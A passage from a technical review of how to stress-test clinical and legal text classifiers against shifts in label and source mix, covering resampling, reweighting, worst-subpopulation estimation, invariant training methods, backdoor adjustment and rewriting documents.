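Other mixes of the two sources can require more notes than the corpus has. If 80% of the notes come from MIMIC, the training set needs 1,600 MIMIC notes and the test set needs another 400. The corpus has only 1,877 MIMIC notes, so this mix is impossible at any value of $\alpha$. The next table repeats the calculation for other mixes, with 2,000 training notes at the same two positive rates and 500 test notes.

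| MIMIC share | Possible α in the test set | What stops it going further |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | The test set needs at least 185 UW positives, and 140 are left |
| 20% | 0 to 3.3 | All 100 MIMIC test notes are already positive |
| 30% | 0 to 6.4 | All 150 MIMIC test notes are already positive |
| 50% | 0 to 43 | Only 171 MIMIC positives are left |
| 60% | 0 to 3.0 | Only 131 MIMIC positives are left |
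| 70% | 0 to 0.7 | Only 91 MIMIC positives are left |
| 80% | none | The corpus has too few MIMIC notes |

At 70% the tester can't make the two rates equal, let alone reverse the training pattern. Ding and colleagues tried 3,417 combinations of 17 mixes and 201 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 10, and could draw only 1,287 of them. By their definitions, $P(Z=\text{MIMIC}) = 0.2$ means a set with 20% MIMIC notes, and the note counts rule out 80%. One sentence in their results says 80%, which can mislead anyone who tries to repeat the experiment.

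### Letting the overall rates move

Many of these draws are impossible because the totals are fixed, so Ding's later dissertation also allows $P(Y)$ and $P(Z)$ to differ between training and testing. This permits larger and often more realistic shifts. With fixed totals, a fall in the positive rate at UW forces a rise in MIMIC, but in practice one hospital may change its referral rules while the other does not.

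The score is harder to interpret when the overall share of positives also changes. Suppose the MIMIC rate stays at 20% and the UW rate falls from 50% to 10%, with half the notes from each source. This also gives $\alpha = 2$, but the overall share of positives falls from 35% to 15%. A classifier that ranks notes at random has an AUPRC close to the share of positives, so its score would fall from about 0.35 to about 0.15 even though it has learned no shortcut. A tester with enough notes should run both versions. The version with fixed totals shows whether the classifier relies on the source, and the other estimates the score the hospital would see if its prediction came true.

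The same problem affects the summary measure in Ding's dissertation. He fits a straight line to the scores across all the test sets,

$$\text{AUPRC} = \text{intercept} + \beta \log_{10}(\alpha_{test}),$$

and takes the size of $\beta$ as the measure of robustness, with zero as the ideal. If the share of positives varies along the line, $\beta$ reflects that as well. A flat line can also belong to a classifier that is equally bad everywhere. Ding therefore reports the AUPRC itself at two points, where $\alpha_{test} = \alpha_{train}$ and where $\alpha_{test} = 1/\alpha_{train}$. For a model trained at 0.2, the second point is at 5.

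### Choosing the range and the direction

In 2023, Ding and colleagues varied the ratio $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05. This grid has 20 values below 1 and 180 above, so an average over it would mostly describe shifts in one direction. On a logarithmic scale, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$ are equally far from 1. Ding's dissertation therefore uses values such as 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and Tan and colleagues use $\log_{10}\alpha$ throughout. A logarithmic scale can't include $\alpha = 0$, where one source has no positives, so the tester has to report results for that test set separately.

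Even on a logarithmic scale, the ratio does not fully describe the shift. Positive rates of 2% and 1% give $\alpha = 2$, and so do rates of 80% and 40%. Knowing the source barely helps a classifier in the first case, because nearly every note from both sources is negative, but it helps a lot in the second. With equal numbers of notes from each source, the correlation between label and source is 0.04 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. Landeiro and Culotta measure the shift by the difference between this correlation in training and in testing, which distinguishes the two cases. The ratio also depends on which label the tester calls positive. With drug use mentioned in 20% of notes from one source and 50% from the other, the ratio is 0.4 if notes that mention it are positive and 1.6 if notes that do not are positive. A report should therefore give the positive rate in each source alongside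 $\alpha$.

The right amount of shift depends on the purpose of the test. If a ward's positive rate has never changed by more than half in past records, a test set within that range gives a fair forecast of performance. More extreme shifts are still useful for finding shortcuts the classifier has learned, because a shortcut that lowers the score by one point under a mild shift is easy to mistake for noise.

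The tester also has to decide which source should have the higher rate of positives in training. A model trained with most positives from UW may fail differently from one trained with most positives from MIMIC, for example because the wording of one source is easier to recognise. Tan and colleagues trained in only one direction and recommend that others try both. In SHAC, reversing the training rates so that MIMIC has 50% positives and UW 20% would take 500 positive MIMIC notes for a training set of 2,000, but only 371 exist. If the test set is a quarter the size of the training set and at least one test set has the same mix, the training set can have at most about 1,187 notes. The tester would then have to cut the original training set to that size too, or an effect of having less data could be mistaken for an effect of direction.

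### What the toolkit automates

Tan and colleagues' DeconDTN-Toolkit resamples any dataset with a binary label and a binary source. The user specifies how often each combination of label and source should occur in the training and test sets. The software samples to match and keeps all of a patient's notes in the same set. It calculates accuracy, F1, AUPRC and calibration error for each source, for the worst source, as an average over sources, and for all documents together. Developers may use each document's source during training and validation, but the classifier doesn't receive it at test time.

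In their experiments, Tan and colleagues train at $\log_{10}\alpha = -0.6$. With their even split of labels and sources, this makes about 80% of records positive in one source and 20% in the other. The test sets range from $-1$ to $1$. They use the one at $-0.6$ as the in-distribution test set and the one at $0.6$, where the two rates are swapped, as the main shifted test set.

These requirements greatly reduce the amount of usable data. The toolkit kept 2,162 of the 4,405 SHAC notes because positive MIMIC notes were scarce. Such notes make up about 10% of the training and validation sets, which together take 80% of the notes, and about 45% of the most extreme test set. Overall, the design needs 17 positive MIMIC notes for every 100 notes, so the 371 available can support a total of about 2,170. Datasets with rarer labels lose a larger share of their records. A set of 16,282 intensive care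 records, with death in hospital as the label, shrank to 1,697, and a collection of 447,998 online comments shrank to 8,207.

Two further settings affect how to interpret a comparison made with the toolkit. Changing the random seed changes which documents the toolkit draws, but with the same seed every training method gets the same documents, so no method gets an easier sample. During training, the toolkit feeds the model equal numbers of documents from each source at every step, which changes the overall mix if the sources differ in size. If a user has 9,000 notes from one hospital and 1,000 from another, the smaller hospital will supply half of what the model sees, five times its share of the notes.

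### Weighting instead of discarding

A tester who has already trained a model can avoid discarding test notes. Since the draw leaves $P(X \mid Y,Z)$ unchanged, the expected accuracy at any $\alpha$ is a weighted average of four numbers, the accuracies on positive and negative notes from each source:

$$\text{accuracy}(\alpha) = \sum_{y,z} P_\alpha(Y=y, Z=z)\,\text{accuracy}(y,z)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of positive UW notes right, 80% of negative UW notes, 70% of positive MIMIC notes and 95% of negative MIMIC notes. In the test set at $\alpha = 0.4$, these four groups make up 25%, 25%, 10% and 40% of the notes, so accuracy is 88.8%. At $\alpha = 2$ they make up 11.7%, 38.3%, 23.3% and 26.7%, and accuracy falls to 83.4%. The tester can calculate the whole curve this way without drawing a second test set.

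This method can use all 2,405 notes left over from training, whereas a drawn test set uses 500. For scores that don't split into four parts, such as AUPRC, the tester can give each note a weight instead. Reweighting the 500 notes at $\alpha = 0.4$ to match the mix at $\alpha = 2$ means counting each positive MIMIC note 2.33 times and each positive UW note 0.47 times. Because 50 positive MIMIC notes then stand in for 117, a few unusual ones can sway the result. The 500 weighted notes carry about as much information as 366 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$.

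Weighting is less dependable than undersampling for building the training set. A large neural network can learn to classify every training note correctly, and then the weights hardly matter. Undersampling changes which notes the model is trained on, so the training set is certain to contain the intended link between label and source.

### More than two labels or sources

A single ratio can't describe four hospitals and three diagnoses. For such cases, Ding has the tester write out the full table of label rates for each hospital, once for training and once for testing, and sample to match both. In his invented example, the labels are no cancer, a benign tumour and a malignant one, and Hospital A's rates are 10%, 10% and 80%. To measure the size of the shift, he suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

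$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It gives a different answer when $P$ and $Q$ trade places, and it becomes infinite when $Q$ gives no probability to a label that occurs under $P$. This happens easily with small hospitals. Ding's Hospital B has no benign tumours in training, so a single one in the test set makes the divergence from test to training infinite. He proposes the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a symmetric alternative, but the formula he prints averages the two Kullback–Leibler divergences and can therefore be infinite as well. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

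$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this lies between 0 and 1. If Hospital A's rates changed from 10%, 10% and 80% to 80%, 10% and 10%, it would be about 0.45. The tester can calculate it for each hospital and average the results, weighting each hospital by its share of the notes.

Finding enough documents for the shift is harder than measuring it. Suppose the source is one of 50 wards, and the smallest has only three positive notes. If every ward must supply the same number of notes, half positive and half negative, the balanced set has at most 300 notes, however many the other wards have. Balancing several attributes at once causes the same shortage. Five binary attributes and a binary label make 64 combinations, and the tester needs enough notes in each. Merging small wards into larger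 groups helps, but it hides any shift between the merged wards.

Continuous attributes, such as pollution levels or how heavily a patient smokes, don't fit this scheme, and Tan and colleagues regard adjusting for them as an open problem. A tester can divide the scale into bands and treat each band as a source, but will then miss changes within a band. If one band covers everyone who smokes at least a pack a day, the tester won't detect a shift from one pack to three.

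### Searching for the worst subpopulation

The procedures so far require the tester to name the attribute that will shift, which is sometimes unknown. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, search one test set for the subpopulation of a given size on which the model does worst.

An invented example with four types of note shows the idea:

| Note type | Share of all notes | Error rate | Share of the worst fifth |
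|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Discharge | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Emergency | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Transfer | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The average error rate is 13%. To find the worst fifth of the notes, the tester starts with the type that has the highest error rate. Transfer notes, with an error rate of 40%, make up half of that fifth, and emergency notes, with a rate of 20%, make up the rest, so the error rate for the whole fifth is 30%. For the worst half of the notes, it would be 20%.

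The size of the subpopulation limits how much more common any type of note can become. In the worst fifth, transfer notes rise from 10% to 50% of the total, and no type could become more than five times as common as before. So 30% is the highest error rate that any change in the mix of types within that limit can cause, as long as the error rate within each type stays the same. A hospital that expects no type to more than double can use the worst half instead.

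Let $s$ be the size of the subpopulation as a share of all documents. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write it as $1-\alpha$, but their $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the shift ratio.) Let $W$ be the attributes whose distribution may change, such as note type, and let $C$ be any attributes whose distribution should stay as it is. If $\mu(W,C)$ is the model's average error on documents with those attributes, the worst-case error is:

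$$R_s = \max_{h}\; \frac{1}{s}\, E\big[h(W,C)\,\mu(W,C)\big] \quad \text{with } 0 \le h \le 1 \text{ and } E[h \mid C] = s$$

The function $h$ gives the fraction of each kind of document to include. In the example, it is 1 for transfer notes, 0.5 for emergency notes and 0 for the others. The condition on $C$ requires the search to take the same share $s$ from every group it must preserve.

Requiring the mix of hospitals to stay the same can change the worst-case error. Suppose the notes come equally from two hospitals, and all the emergency and transfer notes come from the second. Discharge notes make up 40% of the first hospital's notes, and transfer notes make up 20% of the second's. Without the requirement, the worst fifth of the notes comes entirely from the second hospital and has an error of 30%. With it, the search must take a fifth of each hospital's notes. It then selects only discharge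 notes from the first hospital, with 10% error, and only transfer notes from the second, with 40% error, so the worst-case error falls to 25%.

To estimate $R_s$, it helps to write it in another form:

$$R_s = \min_{\eta}\; E\Big[\eta(C) + \frac{1}{s}\max\big(\mu(W,C) - \eta(C),\, 0\big)\Big]$$

Documents whose expected error is above the cut-off $\eta$ belong to the worst subpopulation. (The paper's definition of $\eta$ has a maximum where it should have a minimum.) In the first example the cut-off is 0.20. Only the transfer notes exceed it, by 0.20, and they are a tenth of the total, so the formula gives $0.20 + (0.1 \times 0.20)/0.2 = 0.30$, as before.

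It would be a mistake to sort individual documents by whether the model got them wrong. With 13% errors, the worst fifth would contain every misclassified note and have an error rate of 65%, which only shows that the errors are errors. The search has to predict errors from the attributes, and it has to make those predictions for documents that it did not learn from. Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the test set into several parts. For each part, they use the other parts to fit one model that predicts the classifier's error, $\hat\mu$, and another that predicts the cut-off, $\hat\eta$. If $\ell_i$ is the classifier's actual error on document $i$, their estimate simplifies to:

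$$\hat R_s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat\mu_i \ge \hat\eta_i]\,(\ell_i - \hat\eta_i)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The predicted error $\hat\mu$ is used only to select the worst documents, and their actual errors are used in the average. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate converges to the true value at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ even if the two fitted models converge more slowly. They also derive a confidence interval, which widens as $s$ shrinks, so a claim about the worst 5% of documents needs a very large test set.

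They tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis from 17 vital signs, laboratory results and demographic facts, with no text. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and they held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They asked what would happen if doctors ordered a certain laboratory test more often while patients' demographics and rate of sepsis stayed the same. Doctors had ordered it for 11% of patients, and clinical experts thought 50% was the highest plausible rate at any hospital, which corresponds to $s = 0.21$. An ordinary model became less accurate than predicting "no sepsis" for everyone once $s$ fell below 0.35. A second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering, remained more accurate than that baseline over the whole plausible range.

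Real data from a second hospital provided a check on the estimates. Its patients were similar in age, sex and rate of sepsis, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, which corresponds to $s = 0.47$. The ordinary model's accuracy there almost equalled the estimated worst case for that value. This is encouraging, but it is one model at one hospital, and a worst case is only a lower bound on accuracy.

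The results depended heavily on which factors the test held fixed. When Subbaswamy and colleagues also let demographics and the rate of sepsis change, both models fell below the performance threshold after small shifts, and the second model's advantage almost disappeared. Anyone who ran only that version of the test would have rejected a model that performed acceptably under the change the hospital expected.

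For clinical notes or judgments, $W$ could include the type of document, its length, the ward or court, and the year. If the search could use the whole text, it might select every ambiguous note in the collection, and no change in a hospital would produce only those notes. With a short list of attributes, the tester can look at what the worst subpopulation has in common and ask staff whether such documents are likely to become more frequent. If they are mostly transfer notes from one ward, the tester can then resample by ward to see whether the classifier relies on the ward. Neither method can show how the classifier would perform on documents that the collection lacks. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never appear in an emergency department's data.

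## What resampling tests have found in clinical notes

Tan and colleagues produced the most extensive results by comparing 18 ways of training BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. They trained every model at $\log_{10}\alpha = -0.6$ and ran each method on each dataset with five seeds. The main shifted test set is at $0.6$, where the two sources' positive rates are swapped.

SHAC was one of six datasets. Two others contain notes from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, labeled by whether the patient died in hospital. The source is the route of admission in one (through the emergency department, or by physician referral or normal delivery) and the patient's sex in the other. The remaining three have no clinical text. The hate speech set mixes posts from a white supremacist forum with examples that annotators wrote. The online comments are divided by whether they mention Black people,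 and the sentence pairs by whether they come from fiction.

The table gives worst-group accuracy at $0.6$, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published means and standard deviations using Welch's formula.

| Dataset and source | Standard training | Upsampling | Downsampling | Gain from downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
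| SHAC, by institution | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| Mortality, by admission route | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) |
| Mortality, by sex | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) |
| Hate speech, by collection | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) |
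| Sentence pairs, by genre | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.00 | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) |

Upsampling and downsampling break the link between label and source before training. Upsampling repeats documents from the rare combinations of label and source, and downsampling discards documents from the common ones. On SHAC, each rare combination makes up about a tenth of the training notes, so downsampling keeps only about 520 of 1,300. Downsampling still did as well as upsampling on SHAC and better on four of the other datasets, probably because a large network can memorise the documents that upsampling repeats.

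The gains on mortality by sex, online comments and sentence pairs are far larger than the spread across seeds. The gains on mortality by admission route and hate speech exceed the spread by less, and the gain on SHAC barely exceeds it. Every method received the same documents for a given seed, so the difference in scores within each seed would be a better test of the close cases than these intervals.

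Scores probably fell so little on SHAC because a social history section often states outright whether the patient uses drugs. Death in hospital is much harder to predict from early notes, so a classifier is more likely to rely on any clue from the source. On mortality by admission route, downsampling raised the score by 10 points, but the classifier still did no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.5 on all these test sets.

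### What the shortcut does to the scores

The "worst group" figures in the table appear to be accuracy in the worse of the two sources, not in the worst combination of label and source. Tan and colleagues' scores fell steadily as the test mix moved away from the training mix, whereas accuracy within a combination would have stayed about level.

The researchers also measured AUPRC at $0.6$. When they pooled the notes from both sources, downsampling raised AUPRC from 0.91 to 0.95 on SHAC, from 0.48 to 0.54 on mortality by admission route, and from 0.69 to 0.80 on hate speech. When they calculated AUPRC within each source and averaged the two, downsampling no longer helped, averaging 0.73 over the three datasets compared with 0.74 for standard training.

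The likely explanation is that cues to a note's source shift the predictions for all notes from that source up or down. This can rank one hospital's notes too high when notes from all hospitals are pooled, but it hardly changes their order within the hospital. The model with standard training therefore seems to have learned about as much about the label as the model trained on downsampled data, but it also learned a wrong offset for each source.

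An offset is easier to repair than a bad ranking. A hospital usually knows which ward a note came from, so it could apply the odds correction from the flu example to each ward separately. If a ward's positive rate rises from 20% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the hospital would multiply the classifier's odds for that ward's notes by 16. This correction needs calibrated probabilities and a good estimate of the new rate. Tan and colleagues did not test it, and they assume that the source is unknown at test time.

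### Training the model to ignore the source

Most of the other methods in the comparison belong to invariant learning, which tries to make a model's predictions independent of the source among documents with the same label. If a model achieves this, the chance of any prediction $\hat y$ no longer depends on how labels and sources go together:

$$P(\hat y) = \sum_y P(\hat y \mid y) \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z) = \sum_y P(\hat y \mid y)\,P(y)$$

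As long as the overall share of positives stays the same, so does the error rate.

DANN trains a second network to predict a note's source from the encoder's representation of it, and penalises the encoder when the prediction is right. CDANN does the same but also gives the second network the note's label. CORAL and MMD penalise statistical differences between the representations of notes from different sources. IRM tries to learn a representation on which the same final classifier works best in every source.

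Few of the 17 alternatives to standard training helped. On SHAC, mortality by admission route and hate speech, standard training averaged 0.57. Thirteen of the alternatives averaged between 0.56 and 0.59, while upsampling averaged 0.64 and downsampling 0.65. Some methods did well on a single dataset. CDANN matched downsampling on SHAC at 0.87 but scored 6 points below standard training on hate speech. LfF, which gives extra weight to documents that a deliberately biased model classifies poorly, gained 8 points on mortality and lost 6 on SHAC. Testing 17 alternatives on six datasets gives 102 comparisons with standard training, so a few gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

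Two methods did somewhat better, and both involve balancing. DFR, which scored 0.60, trains a model normally and then refits only its last layer on a balanced subset. LISA, which scored 0.62, blends pairs of documents that share a label but not a source, or a source but not a label. On the three datasets that divide documents by an attribute, LISA averaged 0.60, close to downsampling's 0.62. Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that LISA's gains may come from the balancing rather than the blending.

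The way the researchers chose each method's settings may have worsened the results of invariant learning. They compared worst-group accuracy on validation notes that had the same mix of labels and sources as the training notes. In that mix, a model that recognises the source is more accurate in both sources. If "group" means source, the search favoured settings that let a model rely on the source, which the methods are meant to prevent.

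The settings the search chose fit this explanation. For CAD, another method that tries to hide the source, the search could set the penalty weight as high as 100, but it chose 0.001 or less on all six datasets. For MMD, the range was 0.1 to 10, and the search chose 0.1 on five datasets and 0.4 on the other. For IRM, the chosen settings delayed the full penalty until after the end of training on four of the six datasets. Balanced sampling has no such penalty, so the search could not weaken it in this way.

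This can't fully explain the result, because DANN and CDANN kept substantial penalties on both mortality by admission route and hate speech, and still gained almost nothing. Even so, anyone who repeats the comparison should choose settings by accuracy in the worst combination of label and source, or reweight the validation notes to a balanced mix. Neither method requires looking at the shifted test set.

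### Checkpoints and in-distribution scores

Tan and colleagues found no sign that models learn the right features first and pick up the shortcut later, in which case stopping training early would help. They saved ten checkpoints in each run of standard training. The in-distribution score was high from early on, while the shifted score rose slowly or fell, and it did not come close to the in-distribution score at any checkpoint. So even choosing the checkpoint with the best shifted score (oracle selection) could not have found a robust model.

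The in-distribution score also poorly predicted which of the five runs would perform well under shift. Earlier research on other kinds of shift had often found a strong correlation between in-distribution and shifted scores, known as "accuracy on the line".

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The earlier correlation came from comparing many different models, some much better than others. Tan and colleagues compared five reruns of one model with the same settings. The in-distribution scores of these reruns could hardly differ, and any correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The result shows that picking the rerun with the best in-distribution score does not protect against distribution shift. It does not show whether a much stronger model would also be more robust.

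### Forecasting accuracy from the shift ratio

Tan and colleagues then kept each trained model fixed and plotted its worst-group accuracy against $\log\alpha$ across the test sets. The points fell close to a straight line, with $R^2$ (the share of variation the line explains) between 0.86 and 0.97 on the three datasets with separate sources. They propose that a hospital fit this line before deployment, monitor $\alpha$ in the incoming notes, and use the line to estimate the expected accuracy.

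Most of the straightness comes from the design of the test. With Tan and colleagues' even split of labels and sources, a classifier with sensitivity $s_1$ and specificity $c_1$ in source 1 has this accuracy there:

$$\text{accuracy}_1(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,s_1 + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,c_1$$

Only the two weights change with $\alpha$. The first weight follows a gentle S-curve when plotted against $\log_{10}\alpha$, rising from 0.09 at $-1$ to 0.91 at $1$. A straight line fits this range with an $R^2$ of 0.99, so any classifier whose sensitivity and specificity differ within a source will produce a nearly straight line, whatever it has learned. The slope is still informative because it grows with the gap between $s_1$ and $c_1$, but a tester who has already calculated the exact curve by weighting doesn't need to fit a line.

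Using the line as a forecast depends on two conditions that hold in the simulation but may not hold in a hospital. One is that the overall share of positives stays fixed. The classifier from the weighting example in the previous section had an accuracy of 83.4% at $\alpha = 2$, with positive rates of 23% at UW and 47% in MIMIC. If the rates are 10% and 20%, $\alpha$ is still 2 but accuracy rises to 85.8%, and if they are 40% and 80%, accuracy falls to 80.5%.

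The other condition is that each source's positive and negative notes keep the same characteristics. The tester drew every point on the line from one pool of notes, so the line can't show the effect of a new template, a milder mix of patients or a revised coding rule. If one of these changes lowers sensitivity, accuracy can fall even if $\alpha$ doesn't change.

Monitoring $\alpha$ is also difficult because it requires labels for the incoming notes. Using the classifier's flags instead can give a badly wrong estimate. At true rates of 23% and 47%, the same classifier would flag 37.5% of UW notes and 35.3% of MIMIC notes. From the apparent ratio of 0.94, the hospital would conclude that the two sources had about the same rate, when one rate was double the other. The hospital can correct the flag rates if it knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each source, but this again assumes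 that they haven't changed.

Suppose the hospital instead labels 100 new notes from each source. Its estimate of $\alpha$ would then range from about 1.3 to 3.0. If the overall share of positives is still 35%, the curve gives an accuracy between 82% and 85% for that range. Measuring accuracy directly on the same 200 notes would give a wider interval, about 78% to 89%, but would also reflect any change in the notes themselves. The forecast is more precise with few labels when only the mix has changed, so a hospital could calculate both. If the direct estimate falls well below the curve, something other than the mix has probably changed.

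### Backdoor adjustment and the direction of the shift

Backdoor adjustment, which Landeiro and Culotta adapted to text from causal inference, keeps all the training notes and changes the model. The developer first fits a classifier that receives the source as an extra feature alongside the text. At prediction time the classifier works out the probability once for each possible source and averages the results, weighted by how common each source was in training:

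$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Suppose a classifier would give a note a probability of 0.7 if it came from UW and 0.4 if it came from MIMIC, and each source supplied half the training notes. The adjusted prediction is the average of the two, 0.55, wherever the note was written.

Averaging alone would not remove the shortcut, because words in the note can still reveal the hospital. The extra feature lets the model attribute the difference in positive rates to the source itself rather than to those words. Ding and colleagues encouraged this by coding the source as 10 instead of 1. Their logistic regression penalized squared coefficients, so a coefficient a tenth as large had the same effect with a hundredth of the penalty. The model could therefore account for the difference with the smallest penalty by using the source feature. Values of 1 and 100 gave similar results, but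 with more variation between repetitions.

In the 2023 experiments on SHAC, UW had the higher positive rate in training ($\alpha_{train} = 0.4$). The classifiers used either a list of the words in each note or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning) from a small encoder called Sentence-BERT. When MIMIC had more of the positives in the test sets, the adjusted model did better. At the largest shift in that direction, its AUPRC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher with word lists and 0.04 to 0.06 higher with embeddings. When UW had an even larger share of the positives than in training, the adjusted model's AUPRC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower.

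The loss is expected because a classifier that recognises UW benefits from doing so when UW's notes are even more likely to be positive than before, and the adjustment removes that benefit. A tester who tried only the range above 0.4 would therefore conclude that the adjustment always helps, while one who tried only the range below it would reject the method. Which result matters more depends on the change the hospital expects. If the direction is uncertain, risking a loss of up to 0.02 for a possible gain of up to 0.06 seems reasonable.

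Reversing the training rates as well may change the result again. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and others in which the pattern could vary with the direction of the shift.

Backdoor adjustment has so far worked with logistic regression on fixed features. When Tan and colleagues applied it to a fine-tuned BERT with default settings, worst-group accuracy at $0.6$ on SHAC was 0.52, against 0.83 for standard training. On mortality by sex, it did better than standard training, at 0.39 against 0.28, but was still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Tan and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison because its designers did not intend it for models whose every layer changes during training.

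### Embeddings from larger models

A model trained on vast amounts of text might produce representations that depend less on one hospital's habits. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* with Llama 2, a language model that Meta released that year in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran each text through the model without fine-tuning it, averaged its last layer's outputs over all the words, and trained a logistic regression on the averages.

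The table shows the slope of AUPRC against $\log\alpha_{test}$ for models trained at a ratio of 0.33. A slope of zero would mean that the shift has no effect. The share of positive texts was 48% in SHAC and 44% in the hate speech data.

| Representation | SHAC, plain | SHAC, adjusted | Hate speech, plain | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
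| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Larger Llama 2 models were not more robust than smaller ones. The largest had a slightly steeper slope than the smallest on both datasets, and none of the three had a clearly flatter slope than a classifier based on a plain list of words. At other proportions of positive examples, the models' order changed a little, but the differences stayed small. When the researchers trained the models at a ratio of 3, most of the slopes changed sign, as expected if performance falls as the test mix moves further from the training mix.

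Backdoor adjustment flattened every line, but on hate speech it worked far better for word lists than for Llama 2, removing about 95% of the slope for the word list and roughly half for the largest model. One possible reason is that an embedding spreads source and content information over thousands of numbers, so a single source feature can't easily account for the source's effect. The researchers also coded the source as 10 throughout, and a larger embedding may need a different value. Although the word lists had flatter lines on hate speech, their AUPRC was generally lower than that of the embeddings.

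### Removing the source from a trained model

Two recent methods act on a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe one, the Dual Filter, in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*. They train one copy of BERT to detect dementia from speech transcripts and another to detect the speaker's gender, using only healthy speakers for the second. They then rank the weights in each copy by how much they changed. They treat weights near the top of both lists as suspect and set them to zero in the dementia model. They also tried removing the weights that rank high only on the gender list.

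In one test, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training set, and the ratio was reversed in the test set. The plain model's false positive rate differed by 23 percentage points between healthy men and healthy women. After the researchers removed 10% of the model's weights, the gap fell to 3 points, while AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. A small gap means that the model wrongly flags healthy men and healthy women at similar rates, though both rates could still be high.

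The dataset is small for such a strong result. It has one usable transcript from each of 290 people, and only 107 of those people are men. The researchers needed 250 transcripts from men with dementia for the training and validation sets combined, so they had to reuse many of them. They acknowledge that the duplicates weaken the findings. In Tan and colleagues' larger comparison, the Dual Filter scored within 4 points of standard training on all six datasets, a difference no larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

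DAPPER comes from Ding's 2024 dissertation at the University of Washington and the 2025 study by Ding and others. It builds on task arithmetic, a technique for adding or subtracting the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. A scaling factor sets how strongly DAPPER reduces the effect of the source, and at zero the model is the ordinary fine-tuned one. Ding tested it on RoBERTa and Llama 2 with SHAC, hate speech, and texts labelled for distorted patterns of thought. Ding concludes that the dissertation's methods can make classifiers more robust and improve performance when the shift is extreme. Tan and colleagues suggest trying DAPPER when a stress test reveals a steep drop, but it was not among their 18 methods, so they do not compare it with simple downsampling.

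Llama 2 is the newest language model in any of these experiments, and the 2026 comparison used only BERT. The experiments are weak evidence about a current model that reads a note and follows written instructions, because the tester cannot control the mix of its training data. The tester can, however, control the worked examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains ten notes from each of two hospitals, and eight of the first hospital's notes are positive but only two of the second's. The tester runs the model on a fixed set of test notes, reverses the two counts, and runs it again. The model is probably picking up the link between hospital and label from the prompt if its sensitivity or specificity at either hospital changes more than it does when the tester swaps in different examples with the same counts.

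## Rewriting documents to simulate new authors, styles and facts

Resampling can only select from existing documents. If a hospital is about to introduce a new note template, or its new doctors write full sentences where their predecessors used abbreviations, no selection of old notes will contain the new wording. Likewise, no selection of old cases will contain a dispute on facts that no court in the collection has heard. To simulate these changes, the tester has to produce new text, usually by altering labeled documents.

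Rewriting changes $P(X \mid Y,Z)$, which random resampling holds fixed. It also gives the tester two versions of each document, so they can compare individual answers as well as average scores. If an edit causes a classifier to make 10 new errors and correct 10 old ones, its accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers depended on the wording.

### From typos to complete rewrites

The table shows an invented note and an invented case at several levels of editing. The note is labeled "current drug use", and the case is labeled as one in which the court grants the buyer's claim for a refund.

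| Edit | Clinical note | Facts of a case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patient used cocaine twice last week. Denies alcohol. | The buyer paid in full on 3 May, but the seller never delivered the goods. |
| Typo | Patient used cocane twice last week. Denies alcohol. | The buyer paid in full on 3 May, but the seler never delivered the goods. |
| Abbreviation | Pt used cocaine x2 last wk. Denies EtOH. | B. paid in full on 3 May, but S. never delivered the goods. |
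| Synonym | Patient took cocaine twice last week. Denies drinking. | The purchaser paid in full on 3 May, but the vendor never supplied the goods. |
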